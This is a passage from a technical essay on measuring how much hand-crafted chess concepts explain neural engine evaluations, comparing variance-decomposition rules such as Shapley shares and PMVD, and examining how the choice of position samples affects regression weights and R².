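The first three parts add up to an R² of 0.592. The 0.192 arises only because the two terms tend to favour the same side, and the data don't show which term it should be credited to.

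### One R² and eight rules

Material's correlation with the value is 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.76, and mobility's is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. Material alone would therefore explain 0.76² = 0.578 of the variance, and mobility alone would explain 0.68² = 0.462. The other rules use only these numbers, the weights and the total.

| Rule | Material | Mobility | Total | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
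| Fit alone | 0.578 | 0.462 | 1.040 | How well one term predicts the value without the other |
| Last-in gain | 0.130 | 0.014 | 0.144 | How much R² falls if the researcher drops the term |
| Order of entry, material first | 0.578 | 0.014 | 0.592 | What mobility adds for someone who already counts material |
| Order of entry, mobility first | 0.130 | 0.462 | 0.592 | What material adds for someone who already counts mobility |
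| Squared weights | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.400 | The variance each term would produce if the two were uncorrelated |
| Weight times correlation | 0.456 | 0.136 | 0.592 | The term's covariance with the value, multiplied by its weight |
| Commonality analysis | 0.130 | 0.014 | 0.592, including 0.448 shared | How much of R² either term could supply |
| Shapley shares | 0.354 | 0.238 | 0.592 | The average gain over both orders of entry |

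Material's share of the explained variance ranges from 22 to 98 percent across the rules that divide the full 0.592, although the fit is the same under each rule.

The variance a term explains when fitted alone is the right measure for a beginner who only counts pieces. It can't serve as that term's share, because both terms get credit for their overlap, and here the two values add up to more than 1.

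The last-in gain has the opposite fault. If two terms are nearly identical, dropping either one barely reduces the explained variance, so both look unimportant. Grömping (2007) points out in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition* that this gain is equivalent to the t statistic of the term's weight. A study that ranks its terms by statistical significance therefore ranks them by last-in gain.

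Dividing variance by order of entry requires a reason for the order. Chess has a fairly good one, since people learn piece values before mobility, and AlphaZero also gave weight to material first. Without such a reason, mobility's share could just as well be 0.462 as 0.014.

Multiplying each weight by the term's correlation with the value gives shares that always add up to R², but a share can be negative. In the earlier example with weights of 0.75 and −0.05, the second term would get −0.034 of the variance, which is hard to interpret. Grömping rejects the rule for this reason.

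Commonality analysis leaves the shared part undivided. Here the shared part is 0.592 − 0.130 − 0.014 = 0.448, about three quarters of R², and it could come from either term. This is probably the most honest way to summarize two terms, but thirteen terms have 8,191 parts, one for every combination of terms. The shared part can also be negative. If mobility's weight were −0.5 instead of 0.2, R² would be 0.130, the terms' own parts would be 0.130 and 0.090, and the shared part would be −0.090.

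### Averaging over all orders

Shapley shares remove the dependence on order by averaging each term's contribution over all possible orders of entry. Material adds 0.578 if it enters first and 0.130 if it enters second, so its share is 0.354. Mobility adds 0.462 if it enters first and 0.014 if it enters second, so its share is 0.238. Each term gets the variance that only it explains, plus half of the 0.448 that the two share.

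For n terms, the share of term j is

φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [R²(S with j) − R²(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other terms, |S| is the number of terms in S, and R²(S) is the fit with only those terms. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the terms in S come before j. *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models* (2026) writes the bracket as a squared semi-partial correlation. That is the squared correlation between the value and the part of term j that the terms in S can't predict.

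The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Statisticians reached it separately more than once. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold suggested averaging over orders in a 1980 textbook, and many statisticians still call the result LMG after their initials. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland used the same division in 1991 without recognising it as Shapley's, and Stufken pointed out the connection a year later. In *Analysis of regression in game theory approach* (2001), Lipovetsky and Conklin proposed it again as a remedy for collinearity, which can give apparently useful terms negative contributions to R². Pálsson and Björnsson cite this version in their study of Stockfish.

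Pintér shows that Shapley shares are the only rule that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the total fit, two terms that are interchangeable in the regression must get equal shares, and a term that contributes more in one regression than in another must get more in the first. All three seem hard to reject, but the last is stronger than it looks, because it makes a term's share depend on how much it adds to the fit of every possible set of terms, including sets that leave out the terms the network actually uses.

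Shapley shares are much steadier than weights. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95, the small change in the data that flipped the sign of one weight moves the Shapley shares only from 0.272 and 0.218 to 0.260 and 0.232. However, Shapley shares also bring the shares of correlated terms closer together, as Grömping's formula for two terms shows. Material's squared weight, 0.36, plus half of the 0.192 makes 0.456. The formula then moves 0.102 from material to mobility because material has the larger weight, which leaves material with 0.354.

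### Sampling the orders

Thirteen terms can enter in 6,227,020,800 orders, so researchers often estimate the shares from a random sample of them. They shuffle the terms, add them one at a time, record how much R² rises at each step, and average each term's gains over many shuffles.

If material comes first in six of ten sampled orders, its estimated share is 0.6 × 0.578 + 0.4 × 0.130 = 0.398, and mobility's is 0.194. Both are off by 0.045, but they still add up to the full R² of 0.592. Within each order, the gains from adding the terms one at a time sum to the full R², so the estimated shares do too, however few orders the researcher samples.

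A linear regression with thirteen terms doesn't really need sampling, because the billions of orders involve only 8,192 different sets of terms. A computer can work out R² for every set from a single table of covariances, probably in seconds.

A more important choice is how to leave a term out. Lindeman, Merenda and Gold's version refits the regression for each set of terms, so mobility can stand in for material when material is missing. The alternative is to fit the full model once, keep its weights, and set the missing terms to zero. R² is then 0.552 when the prediction is 0.6 × material and 0.232 when it is 0.2 × mobility. The average gains are 0.456 for material and 0.136 for mobility, the same as weight times correlation. This holds for any number of terms if each has an average of zero. Two programs that both report "Shapley values of R²" can therefore produce different rows of the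 table above.

In his thesis, Pálsson describes the sampling method as one that starts from a baseline, such as every input set to zero, and adds features one by one. It is unclear from this description whether he and Björnsson refitted the regression at each step.

### Shares for Stockfish's two evaluations

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* gives Shapley shares of R² for all thirteen terms, once with NNUE's evaluation as the target and once with the classical evaluation. The table shows the six terms with the largest shares for NNUE, and each share as a percentage of its column's total.

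| Term | NNUE | Classical | NNUE, % of total | Classical, % of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 | 55.0 | 57.3 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 | 25.0 | 14.7 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 | 7.3 | 4.5 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 | 2.5 | 8.6 |
| Other seven terms | 0.013 | 0.038 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
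| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 | | |

Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that NNUE puts less weight on material than the classical evaluation does. Material's share falls from 0.573 to 0.412, but the total of all the shares is also smaller for NNUE because the terms explain less of its evaluation. As a proportion of what the terms explain, material hardly changes. King safety is a much clearer case of reduced weight, since its proportion falls by more than two thirds. The proportions for winnable and passed pawns rise by more than half.

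Every term in the classical evaluation has a weight of exactly 1, yet in the classical column material has a share of 0.573 and queens 0.001. The difference comes from how much each term varies over the 100,000 positions and how strongly it correlates with the other terms. A queens score that is nearly always zero can't explain much variance, even if it decides the game in the few positions where it isn't zero.

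### A column that doesn't add up

The classical shares add up to 1.000, as they should. The NNUE shares add up to 0.749, which conflicts, as mentioned earlier, with the R² of about 50 percent or less that Pálsson and Björnsson give for the full regression.

Rounding can't explain the gap, because thirteen numbers rounded to three decimals can be off by at most 0.0065 in total. Sampling can't explain it either if each sampled order covers all the terms, as in the method the thesis describes. Nor would it help if the table divided the correlation instead of its square, since 0.749 squared is 0.561, which is still more than half.

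The zero baseline could raise the total. If the model's prediction with every term at zero is far from NNUE's average evaluation, R² starts below zero, and the gains add up to more than the final R². To raise the total from 0.50 to 0.749, the starting prediction would have to miss the average by half a standard deviation. But the same procedure gave a total of 1.000 for the classical evaluation, so its starting prediction must have almost exactly matched the average. Both could be true only if the terms' averages cancelled under the classical weights but not under NNUE's, which seems unlikely.

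The two figures may come from different runs or different samples, but neither the paper nor the thesis explains the difference. The thirteen terms could therefore explain under half of NNUE's evaluation or about three quarters of it, a wide range for the best-known figure of its kind. Rerunning the regression on the same positions with Pálsson's code should resolve the discrepancy.

The proportions in the table are more reliable than the total if the error multiplied every share by the same factor, but they could also be wrong if the error came from the baseline.

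### Credit for a term the network ignores

The main objection to Shapley shares is that a term can get a large share even if the network does not use it. Suppose the value depends on material with a weight of 0.8 and not at all on mobility, and the correlation between the two is again 0.8. R² is 0.64, all of it due to material. But mobility alone would explain (0.8 × 0.8)² = 0.410, because it tends to be high when material is high. Mobility adds 0.410 if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, so its share is 0.205, almost a third of the explained variance, even though its weight is zero.

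*Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026) has a similar case in which an input with a coefficient of 0.001 gets a Shapley share of 0.2028. According to the paper, statisticians have long known of the problem.

Winnable may be a real example. NNUE gives this term a lower weight than the classical evaluation does, but a higher Shapley share, 0.187 against 0.147. A simplified sample shows how this can happen. Let T be the sum of the other twelve terms, treated as a single term. Winnable is −0.66 × T in a quarter of the positions, which are endings with opposite-coloured bishops, and zero elsewhere. Winnable's share is 0.071 for an evaluation that adds it to T with full weight, and 0.125 for an evaluation that equals T and ignores winnable. The Shapley rule gives winnable credit for the information it contains about the other terms.

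Defenders can reply that a Shapley share describes the predictive information in a term, not whether the network uses it. The 0.205 is then correct, because someone who knows only the mobility score can predict the network's value fairly well. This reply is sound, but only for cases where material is unknown. Grömping grants that when every term with a nonzero weight is available, a term with a weight of zero adds nothing to the prediction, so it is reasonable to require that it get no credit.

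Grömping gives a causal argument for the way Shapley shares even out credit between correlated terms. Suppose a network's evaluation depends directly on mobility but not on material. Winning a rook would still raise the evaluation, because the rook brings mobility with it, so a share of zero for material would be misleading. If the evaluation instead depends directly on material but not on mobility, a share of zero for mobility is correct. The regression can't show which term drives the other, and Grömping considers the evening-out a sensible precaution when nobody knows. The precaution is less necessary for chess, since we know that pieces produce mobility within a position.

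Barry Feldman designed proportional marginal variance decomposition (PMVD) so that a term with a weight of zero gets no credit. PMVD also averages over orders, but it gives more weight to orders in which the strong terms come first. In the main example, which has two terms, the order that starts with material gets a weight of 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.9. Material's share is then 0.9 × 0.578 + 0.1 × 0.130 = 0.533, and mobility's is 0.059.

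Shapley and PMVD differ most when the correlation is very high. With weights of 0.6 and 0.2, R² approaches 0.64 as the correlation approaches 1. The Shapley shares approach 0.32 each, while the PMVD shares approach 0.576 and 0.064. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022), which studies a generalisation of PMVD, warns that Shapley's equal split can leave researchers without a clear ranking.

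But a clear ranking is of little use if its weights are unstable. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, the small change in the data raises the second term's PMVD share from 0.002 to 0.035 and its Shapley share from 0.218 to 0.232. In Grömping's simulations with four terms, PMVD shares also varied more from sample to sample when the terms had positive correlations. The *relaimpo* package for R computes several of these rules, and CRAN's *Package ‘relaimpo’* (2023) recommends the Shapley rule. The page also recommends an extended version of the package for users outside the United States, which is the only version that includes PMVD. Grömping suggests trying both rules, and that seems right for chess. The choice between them hardly matters if their results agree, while a disagreement means that the terms overlap too much for a single ranking.

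Shapley shares also depend on how finely the researcher divides the concepts. Suppose the list contains mobility twice under two names. The total R² stays at 0.592, but material enters first in a third of the orders instead of half, and its share falls from 0.354 to 0.279. The two copies of mobility get 0.157 each, or 0.313 together, which is more than material gets. No one would include an exact copy on purpose, but Stockfish 14.1 has separate terms for knights, bishops, rooks and queens, which Narayanan and colleagues treat as one term. Pintér's solution is to have a group of terms enter and leave together, as a single player in the game. The researcher then has to choose the groups before seeing the shares.

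### Removing pieces instead of terms

All these rules use positions as they are. Another approach is to change the board and see how the engine's evaluation changes, which tests what the engine uses rather than only what its evaluation correlates with. A piece's Shapley value is exactly zero if removing it never changes the evaluation, whichever of the other pieces are on the board.

A piece can be valued by removing it and measuring how much the evaluation changes, which corresponds to the last-in gain. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) records a change to Stockfish that displays such values for NNUE. In its example, a complicated middlegame position, White's queen is worth +12.4 pawns and Black's only 5.04. The values of all 23 pieces other than the kings add up to +16.19 for White, although NNUE evaluates the position at +1.54. Last-in gains are too small for overlapping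 terms, but they can be far too large for pieces that depend on each other, because removing any one of them can ruin the position. Tang and colleagues, who value pieces in the same way, list this neglect of interactions as a limitation.

Spinnato averages over many combinations of removed pieces, which avoids the problem. The formula is the same as for terms, except that a position's expected score replaces R² and the starting point is a board with only the two kings, which counts as 0.5. Each extra piece doubles the number of boards, so Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, which takes around five minutes. The starting position has 30, and evaluating every combination at his limit of 0.1 seconds per board would take more than three years.

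In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 has a value in Black's favour because it blocks a checkmate by White on several of the altered boards. In another, a white rook on f6 has a much higher value than a black queen on h8 when Stockfish is used, while the two are about equal with Leela. But a piece's value is an average over boards with many other pieces missing, so it doesn't show what would happen if only that piece were removed. Kings get no value, since no engine can evaluate a board without one.

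The results can't easily be translated into concept terms. In Stockfish's example position, White has bishops on e2 and e3. Removing the one on e2 lowers White's material and breaks up the bishop pair, which changes imbalance. The bishops term also changes, as does mobility, partly because White's rook on g2 gains squares along the second rank. The multiplier in the space term falls because White has one fewer piece. Even a term whose formula is unaffected can change, because the blend of middlegame and endgame scores depends on the material left on the board. The bishop's value of 4.54 pawns is the combined effect of all these changes on the network, and there is no way to remove only the mobility while keeping the bishop on the board.

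Removing a piece can also produce a position that could never occur in a game. In the same example, a black pawn on h4 is worth +1.17 pawns to White. The pawn stands between Black's rook on h5 and White's king on h1, and it is Black's turn, so without the pawn Black could capture the king. NNUE still evaluates this board, but it learned from legal positions, so there is little reason to trust the result.

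When a board is illegal, Spinnato's program gives the move to the other side, and if the board is still illegal, it counts it as a draw. Changing whose move it is can alter the evaluation for reasons unrelated to the removed piece. Tang and colleagues leave illegal boards out. About 1 percent of their values are missing, either for this reason or because Stockfish's search doesn't always give the same result, and they didn't check whether the gaps bias the rest. The gaps are unlikely to be random, since a piece that shields its king is often important. One missing value is for Black's rook on g6, which blocked an attack on Black's king in a tie-break game of the 2023 World Championship between Ian Nepomniachtchi and Ding Liren.

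Removing a piece can also switch NNUE to a different one of its eight sub-networks. The example position has 25 pieces, the fewest that its sub-network handles, so removing any piece switches NNUE to the sub-network for smaller piece counts. Those two sub-networks' evaluations of the unchanged position differ by only 0.06 pawns, but the evaluation from the sub-network for 29 or more pieces differs from both by about 3 pawns. In a position with 29 pieces, a piece's apparent value could therefore come largely from the switch.

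Moving a piece changes fewer terms than removing it. If a knight moves from the edge of the board to the centre, the piece count, the imbalance score and the sub-network used stay the same. But mobility and the knights term still change together, and material changes with them because Stockfish's material term includes a bonus for the square the piece stands on.

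## How human-game and self-play positions change weights and R²

Every weight, R² and Shapley share depends on the sample of positions as well as the network. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* reports shares for positions from a dataset generated by Leela Chess Zero, while McGrath and colleagues took their positions from human games. Switching between the two kinds of positions can change R² a great deal even if the network stays the same.

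### How AlphaZero generates its games

With the same search settings, AlphaZero plays nearly the same game every time, so its training has to add randomness. For the first 30 plies (a ply is a move by one player), it picks moves at random, with higher probability for those its search visited more. After that, it always plays the most visited move. It also adds random noise to a quarter of the network's move probabilities before the search.

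Self-play training games include positions that AlphaZero would avoid in its best play. According to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, White scored 54.1 percent in games from the end of training, 51.8 percent at one second per move and 50.8 percent at one minute per move. Draws were also more common at one minute than at one second. A sample of training games therefore probably contains more decisive advantages than a sample of AlphaZero's strongest games.

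In 80 percent of the training games, AlphaZero resigns when its expected score is 5 percent or less. On the illustrative curve used earlier for converting centipawns, that score corresponds to a deficit of about 5.1 pawns, so these games contain few positions with a larger deficit. The other 20 percent continue until the game ends or reaches 512 plies. AlphaZero's training doesn't reward a quick win, so a side that is far ahead may play on for a long time, and these games can supply many positions with a decisive lead.

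Training takes at most 30 positions per game on average, because positions a move apart are strongly correlated. A limit per game also reduces the influence of long games. Suppose the resigned games have 100 positions each and the other games have 200. The other games are a fifth of all games but supply a third of all positions. If the researcher takes 30 positions from every game, the longer games supply only a fifth of the positions.

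Games that researchers generate for analysis follow different rules. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* used 10,000 games at one second per move, in which the engine sampled its moves only during the first 20 plies. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that are encoded in AlphaZero but unknown to people. They started 1,308 games from positions in an encyclopedia of openings and let AlphaZero play without further randomness. So "AlphaZero's own positions" can refer to several populations of positions.

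### How researchers sample human games

ChessBase's archive includes games from as early as 1475, so McGrath and colleagues' random sample probably mixes players of very different strength. Lichess has an even wider range, with more than 7.5 billion online games by players at every level. Narayanan and colleagues controlled for strength by sampling evenly from 25 rating bands, from 400–499 up to 2800–2899, so each band supplies 4 percent of their training positions even though players rated 2800 are far rarer than players rated 1500.

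Player strength probably affects the spread of material. Weaker players lose pieces more often, and many of them play on where a grandmaster would resign. Grandmasters also agree to draws in level positions, which keeps some long, balanced endgames out of the archives.

Even two samples of elite chess can differ noticeably. Tang and colleagues built one dataset from classical games between grandmasters in 2023 and another from Magnus Carlsen's games, which range from one-minute online games to classical tournaments. The first has about 12.26 million piece values from 533,540 positions (23.0 per position), and the second has 11.67 million from 549,410 positions (21.2 per position). Nearly every piece except the kings gets a value, so the average position in the Carlsen set has almost two fewer pieces. The best model's average error was also about 8 centipawns larger on the Carlsen set.

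Any set of positions from human games contains duplicates that have to be dealt with. In 100,000 games, the starting position occurs 100,000 times. If games average 80 positions, that is 1.25 percent of the total, but the position counts only once after duplicates are removed. The share of duplicates grows with the size of the archive. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, collected the distinct positions from up to 10 million Lichess games. They kept about 59 per game from 10,000 games and 53 per game from the full set.

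How often each position counts can matter a lot. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network on the distinct positions, each equally likely, and another on the same positions at their original frequencies. The first solved 83.3 percent of a set of chess puzzles and the second 49.9 percent. A regression with a few weights has much less to learn than such a network, so the effect on its weights should be smaller. But removing duplicates mainly removes opening positions with level material, so material varies more among the remaining positions.

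McGrath and colleagues recognised duplicates by their FEN, a standard one-line description of a position. A full FEN includes two move counters, so if they compared full FENs, the same board reached on move 8 in one game and move 9 in another counted as two positions.

### Measured differences between human and AlphaZero games

AlphaZero varies White's first move more than top human players did at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety using entropy, which is higher when the choices are more evenly spread. The human games had an entropy of 1.87 bits, the same as a choice among 3.7 equally likely moves. After a million training steps, the move probabilities of three AlphaZero networks had entropies of 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to 6.8 to 8.1 moves. Part of the networks' variety comes from the noise and random moves in their training games.

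The openings AlphaZero plays also vary between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, Black can answer White's third move by bringing out the king's knight. Two of four networks gave this reply a probability of about 90 percent, and the other two gave it less than 8 percent. Self-play games from one run could therefore contain many positions that are rare in another's.

The choice of opening also affects the results. McGrath and colleagues played the network from 128,000 training steps against the one from 64,000 steps in 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones. The draw rate was 33.8 percent in the sharp openings and 58.4 percent in the quiet ones. Self-play games that start from chosen openings could therefore contain more or fewer decided positions than games in which the engine chooses its own openings.

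Human games also tend to be shorter, according to *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*. But in one endgame that Schut and colleagues showed to a grandmaster, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw with a pawn move. The grandmaster called it practically "a wrong move", because other moves carried no risk for Black and gave White chances to make a mistake. AlphaZero rates two drawing moves equally, even if one makes the game much harder for the opponent.

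The most useful comparison for a surrogate regression would be the spread of material and of the evaluation in human games and self-play games, but these figures are hard to find. McGrath and colleagues must have calculated the spread of their six terms, since they divided by it, but the preprint's description of the fit doesn't list the values. Ruoss and colleagues plot a distribution of win percentages, but it covers the position after every legal move, including bad moves that nobody played.

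Schut and colleagues compared how AlphaZero's network represents positions from human games and positions from AlphaZero's games. They took 17,184 positions of each kind and calculated the rank of the activations in several layers. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the activations vary. If one activation were always exactly twice another, the two would count as one direction.

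| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last layer before the two heads | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Value head, first layer | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value head, second layer | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Policy head, first layer | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's positions use about 5 percent more directions than human positions in the last shared layer, although the human positions are slightly more varied at the input. Schut and colleagues take this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. The difference almost disappears in the value head, which produces the number that a surrogate regression predicts.

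That is mildly reassuring for fits on human positions, but rank is a crude measure because it counts a direction the same whether the activations vary along it a little or a lot. Material could vary four times as much in one set as in the other without changing the rank.

### The same weight with a high or low R²

Suppose a network's evaluation is β times the material difference x, plus a remainder that is unrelated to material and has a standard deviation of σ. A regression on material then has

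R² = β²Var(x) / (β²Var(x) + σ²).

The table uses a weight of 1 and an unexplained standard deviation of 0.8 pawns for every set.

| Standard deviation of material | Weight | Standardised weight | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pawns | 1 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 pawn | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 pawns | 1 | 2 | 0.86 |
| 3 pawns | 1 | 3 | 0.93 |

Someone who samples close games would find that material explains 28 percent of the network's evaluation, while someone who samples one-sided games from the same network would find 86 percent or more. Both figures would be correct. A pawn has the same weight in both sets, and the prediction errors are the same size. R² differs only because material varies more in the one-sided games.

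A study can avoid much of the confusion by reporting the unexplained standard deviation, in pawns or expected score, alongside R². In this example it is 0.8 pawns in every row, which shows that the concepts match the network's evaluations equally closely. In real sets, this standard deviation could also differ, for example if one set has more positions with attacks on the king.

Like R², standardised weights depend on the choice of positions, because each is a raw weight multiplied by the term's standard deviation. Suppose material and king safety both have a raw weight of 1, and king safety has a standard deviation of 0.8 pawns in both sets of positions. If material's standard deviation is 2 pawns, the standardised weights are 2 for material and 0.8 for king safety. If it is 0.5, they are 0.5 and 0.8, and king safety ranks above material. The ranking of AlphaZero's six weights therefore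 applies to positions from human games, and positions from AlphaZero's own games could produce a different ranking.

If a term doesn't vary across a set of positions, the set contains no information about that term's weight. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024) similarly warn in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* that an engine trained only on level positions will give away two rooks and still evaluate the position as equal.

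### How the slope changes on a curve

The spread of a concept's values across positions affects R², and it also affects the raw weight if the true relation is curved rather than straight. Suppose the network's value is tanh(x/4), where x is the material difference in pawns. In a set where x is always +1 or −1, the value is ±0.245, so a fitted line has a slope of 0.245 per pawn. In a set where x is always +6 or −6, the value is ±0.905 and the slope is 0.905/6, or 0.151. The fitted weight of a pawn is almost 40 percent lower in the second set because the curve is flatter there.

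A mixed set gives a slope in between, but much closer to the lower one than you would expect from the proportions of the mix. If 90 percent of the positions are at ±1 and 10 percent at ±6, least squares gives a slope of 0.170. Positions with a large material difference have more influence on the fitted line because each position counts in proportion to the square of its material difference. A few long, one-sided games can therefore noticeably change the weight of material.

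The line fits each unmixed set perfectly, so R² is 1 on the set used to fit it and doesn't reveal the problem. When the slope from the ±6 set is used to predict the values in the ±1 set, R² is 0.85. When the slope from the ±1 set is used to predict the values in the ±6 set, R² is only 0.61.

With tanh as the link function, the fitted weight would be 0.25 in every set. If tanh describes how AlphaZero's value depends on the terms, the AlphaZero fit should therefore depend less on its positions than the linear fit to NNUE. But a link function can't correct for every change. If king safety matters more with queens on the board, its weight will still depend on how many positions in the set have queens.

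### Keeping only unequal positions

McGrath and colleagues fit piece values only on positions with unequal piece counts, which has little effect on the weights but can raise R² considerably.

Suppose material is unequal in 40 percent of a set's positions, where the difference has a standard deviation of 2 pawns, and level in the rest. The variance of the material difference over the whole set is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. With the same weight and remainder as before, R² is 1.6/2.24, or 0.71. Dropping the level positions raises it to 0.86. In a set of closer games, where only 15 percent of the positions are unequal, the same filter raises R² from 0.48 to 0.86. The two sets differ only in their share of level positions, so removing those positions makes them look alike.

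Keeping only positions with unequal pieces also increases the share of unfinished exchanges. If 100 of 1,000 positions are in the middle of an exchange, and all 100 are among the 400 with unequal pieces, the share rises from 10 percent to 25 percent. Unfinished exchanges lower the weights in a least-squares fit, as the example with the ten knights showed.

Dropping positions because of the network's value distorts the fit more than dropping them because of material. Suppose ten positions have a material lead of three pawns, and the network scores five of them at +4 and five at +2. The average is 3, which gives a weight of 1 per pawn. If the researcher removes every position with a score above 3.5, only the five at +2 remain, and the weight falls to 0.67. Early resignation works somewhat like this, because AlphaZero ends a game when its own expected score is low enough, so a side that is five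 pawns down resigns unless it has an attack. The tanh fit limits the distortion, since nearly all the missing positions are on the flat part of the curve.

### Piece values from self-play

The piece values quoted earlier from AlphaZero's own games (knight 3.05, bishop 3.33, rook 5.63, queen 9.5) come from the results of the 10,000 games played at one second per move. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* warns against treating them as a gold standard, because the sample doesn't capture the full diversity of human play and the games are longer than human ones.

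Three of the four values are within the ranges chess writers have proposed, and the rook is slightly above its usual range of 4.5 to 5.5. The later fit on human games also gave values close to the conventional ones, so the source of the positions doesn't seem to matter much for the order and size of piece values. But the later fit also changed the target and the loss, and the effects of these changes could partly cancel the effect of changing the positions.

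The same method gave different values for chess with slightly different rules. The rook was worth 5.02 pawns in games without castling and 4.76 in games where stalemate counts as a win, although it moves the same way in both as in standard chess. The rule changes may well alter the rook's value. Without castling, for example, rooks take longer to join the game. But the table gives no error margins, so some of the difference could be sampling error.

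The stage of the game has a clearer effect. Pálsson and Björnsson fitted piece values separately for different phases and found that pieces lose value relative to the pawn as the game goes on, in both NNUE and the classical evaluation. They suggest that pawns become more active in the endgame, where an extra pawn is often decisive.

The mix of phases can change the piece values in a fit over the whole game. Suppose pawns and knights have weights of 0.8 and 3.2 in the middlegame, and 1.2 and 3.0 in the endgame. A knight is then worth 4 pawns in the middlegame and 2.5 in the endgame. If both terms vary equally in the two phases, a set with 70 percent middlegames gives a knight value of about 3.4 pawns, and a set with 70 percent endgames gives about 2.8.

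By this reasoning, AlphaZero's longer games should produce lower piece values than human games if the extra length consists of endgames. The values of 3.05 to 9.5 are not low, so either the effect is small in those games or something else offsets it. One possible offset is the regression target. A regression on results measures how often a material lead turned into a win, which may give a rook a different value than a regression on the network's estimate would.

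Game phase probably affects the other terms too. Pálsson and Björnsson trained probes for each of NNUE's eight piece-count ranges. The probes for passed pawns and winnable became more accurate as pieces left the board, while the probe for material was accurate throughout. King safety and threats were hard to predict overall, but less so early in the game and near the end. Passed pawns and winnable would probably get more credit in a set with many endgames than in one with many middlegames, although probe accuracy isn't the same as a weight.

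### Human positions or the engine's own

McGrath and colleagues give a good reason for using the same human games at every stage of training. AlphaZero's play changes as it learns, so the distribution of concepts in positions from its current games would change too. Their argument is about probes, but it applies equally to the value regression. AlphaZero's first million training positions came from completely random games, where material was presumably very uneven. If the standard deviation of material fell from 3 pawns to 1 during training, R² would fall from 0.93 to 0.61, as the earlier table shows, even if the network's evaluation of every position stayed the same.

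This argument only justifies using the same positions for every snapshot. The researchers could have taken those positions from the final network's games instead of human games.

In an experiment that taught concepts to an earlier version of AlphaZero, Schut and colleagues took the random positions from AlphaZero's games because these are of higher quality and closer to the network's training data. The second reason matters for a surrogate regression because a network's evaluation may be erratic in positions unlike those it trained on. The errors would end up in the residual, where a reader could mistake them for chess knowledge that the terms lack. The nearly equal ranks in the value head suggest that human positions are not very different from those AlphaZero trained on, but they don't rule out such errors.

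Human positions are also not biased towards any engine, so researchers can use them to compare AlphaZero with Stockfish. Using positions from each engine's own games would mix differences in evaluation with differences in play. Human positions also suit researchers who want to know how far familiar concepts explain an engine's evaluations of human games. An engine's own positions are better for studying what guides its play.

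Even those may be the wrong population, because an engine evaluates far more positions during its search than appear on the board. Most of them follow moves that a good player would reject. When Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in the positions from 1,000 games, the win percentages were skewed towards zero because most moves were bad. Searched positions would probably include more lost pieces and a wider spread of material, and a regression on them would probably have a higher R².

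No published value regression seems to fit the same network's evaluations on both human-game and self-play positions. This would be a small project with Leela or an old version of Stockfish. A researcher would fit the weights separately on each set of positions, test both fits on both sets, and report the spread of every term. If R² differed but the weights and the unexplained standard deviation agreed, the spread of the terms would explain the difference. If the weights differed, the likely causes would be a curved relationship that the model doesn't match, a different mix of game phases, or a concept missing from the list.

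### Quiet positions

Many engine developers train only on quiet positions, where no capture or other tactic is about to change the balance. Tan and Watkinson Medina give an explicit rule, developed for Chinese chess. They drop a position if a king is in check, or if the evaluation without search differs by more than 60 centipawns from a quiescence search or by more than 70 centipawns from a full search. A quiescence search mainly follows captures until the position settles.

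They apply the rule to every position one legal move away from those in 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 engine games. They also recommend a mix of evaluations, with at least half between −100 and +100 centipawns and at least 40 percent outside that range. The R² of a surrogate regression on such a set would depend heavily on how the positions were chosen.

They report that unsettled positions make the training error much larger and the network worse, but they give no figures for the comparison. Their final network was about 100 Elo points stronger than a simple hand-written evaluation, which shows that training on the filtered data worked, but not how much the filter contributed.

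The filter would raise R² in a surrogate regression as well. Suppose 80 percent of the positions are quiet, and the unexplained part of the evaluation has a standard deviation of 0.6 pawns in those positions and 2 pawns in the rest. If material has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 2 pawns in both groups, R² is 0.79 for the whole set and 0.92 for the quiet positions alone.

The filter's effect on R² depends on which evaluation it uses. If it compares the classical evaluation with a search, it removes positions where the human terms are badly wrong. A network that recognises tactics would disagree with the terms in many of those positions, so removing them discards evidence against the terms and raises R² almost automatically. A filter that uses the network's own evaluation instead removes positions the network misjudges. A fairer rule would use neither evaluation. It could exclude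 positions where a king is in check or where, by a simple count of captures, one side can win material. Stockfish's old code already excludes positions with a king in check, because it gives no evaluation for them.

Both choices are valid. A fit on quiet positions measures how well the terms describe the network's positional judgement, while a fit on all positions also covers its ability to see tactics without a search. Reporting the two R² values together would be most useful.

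### Splitting training and test positions by game

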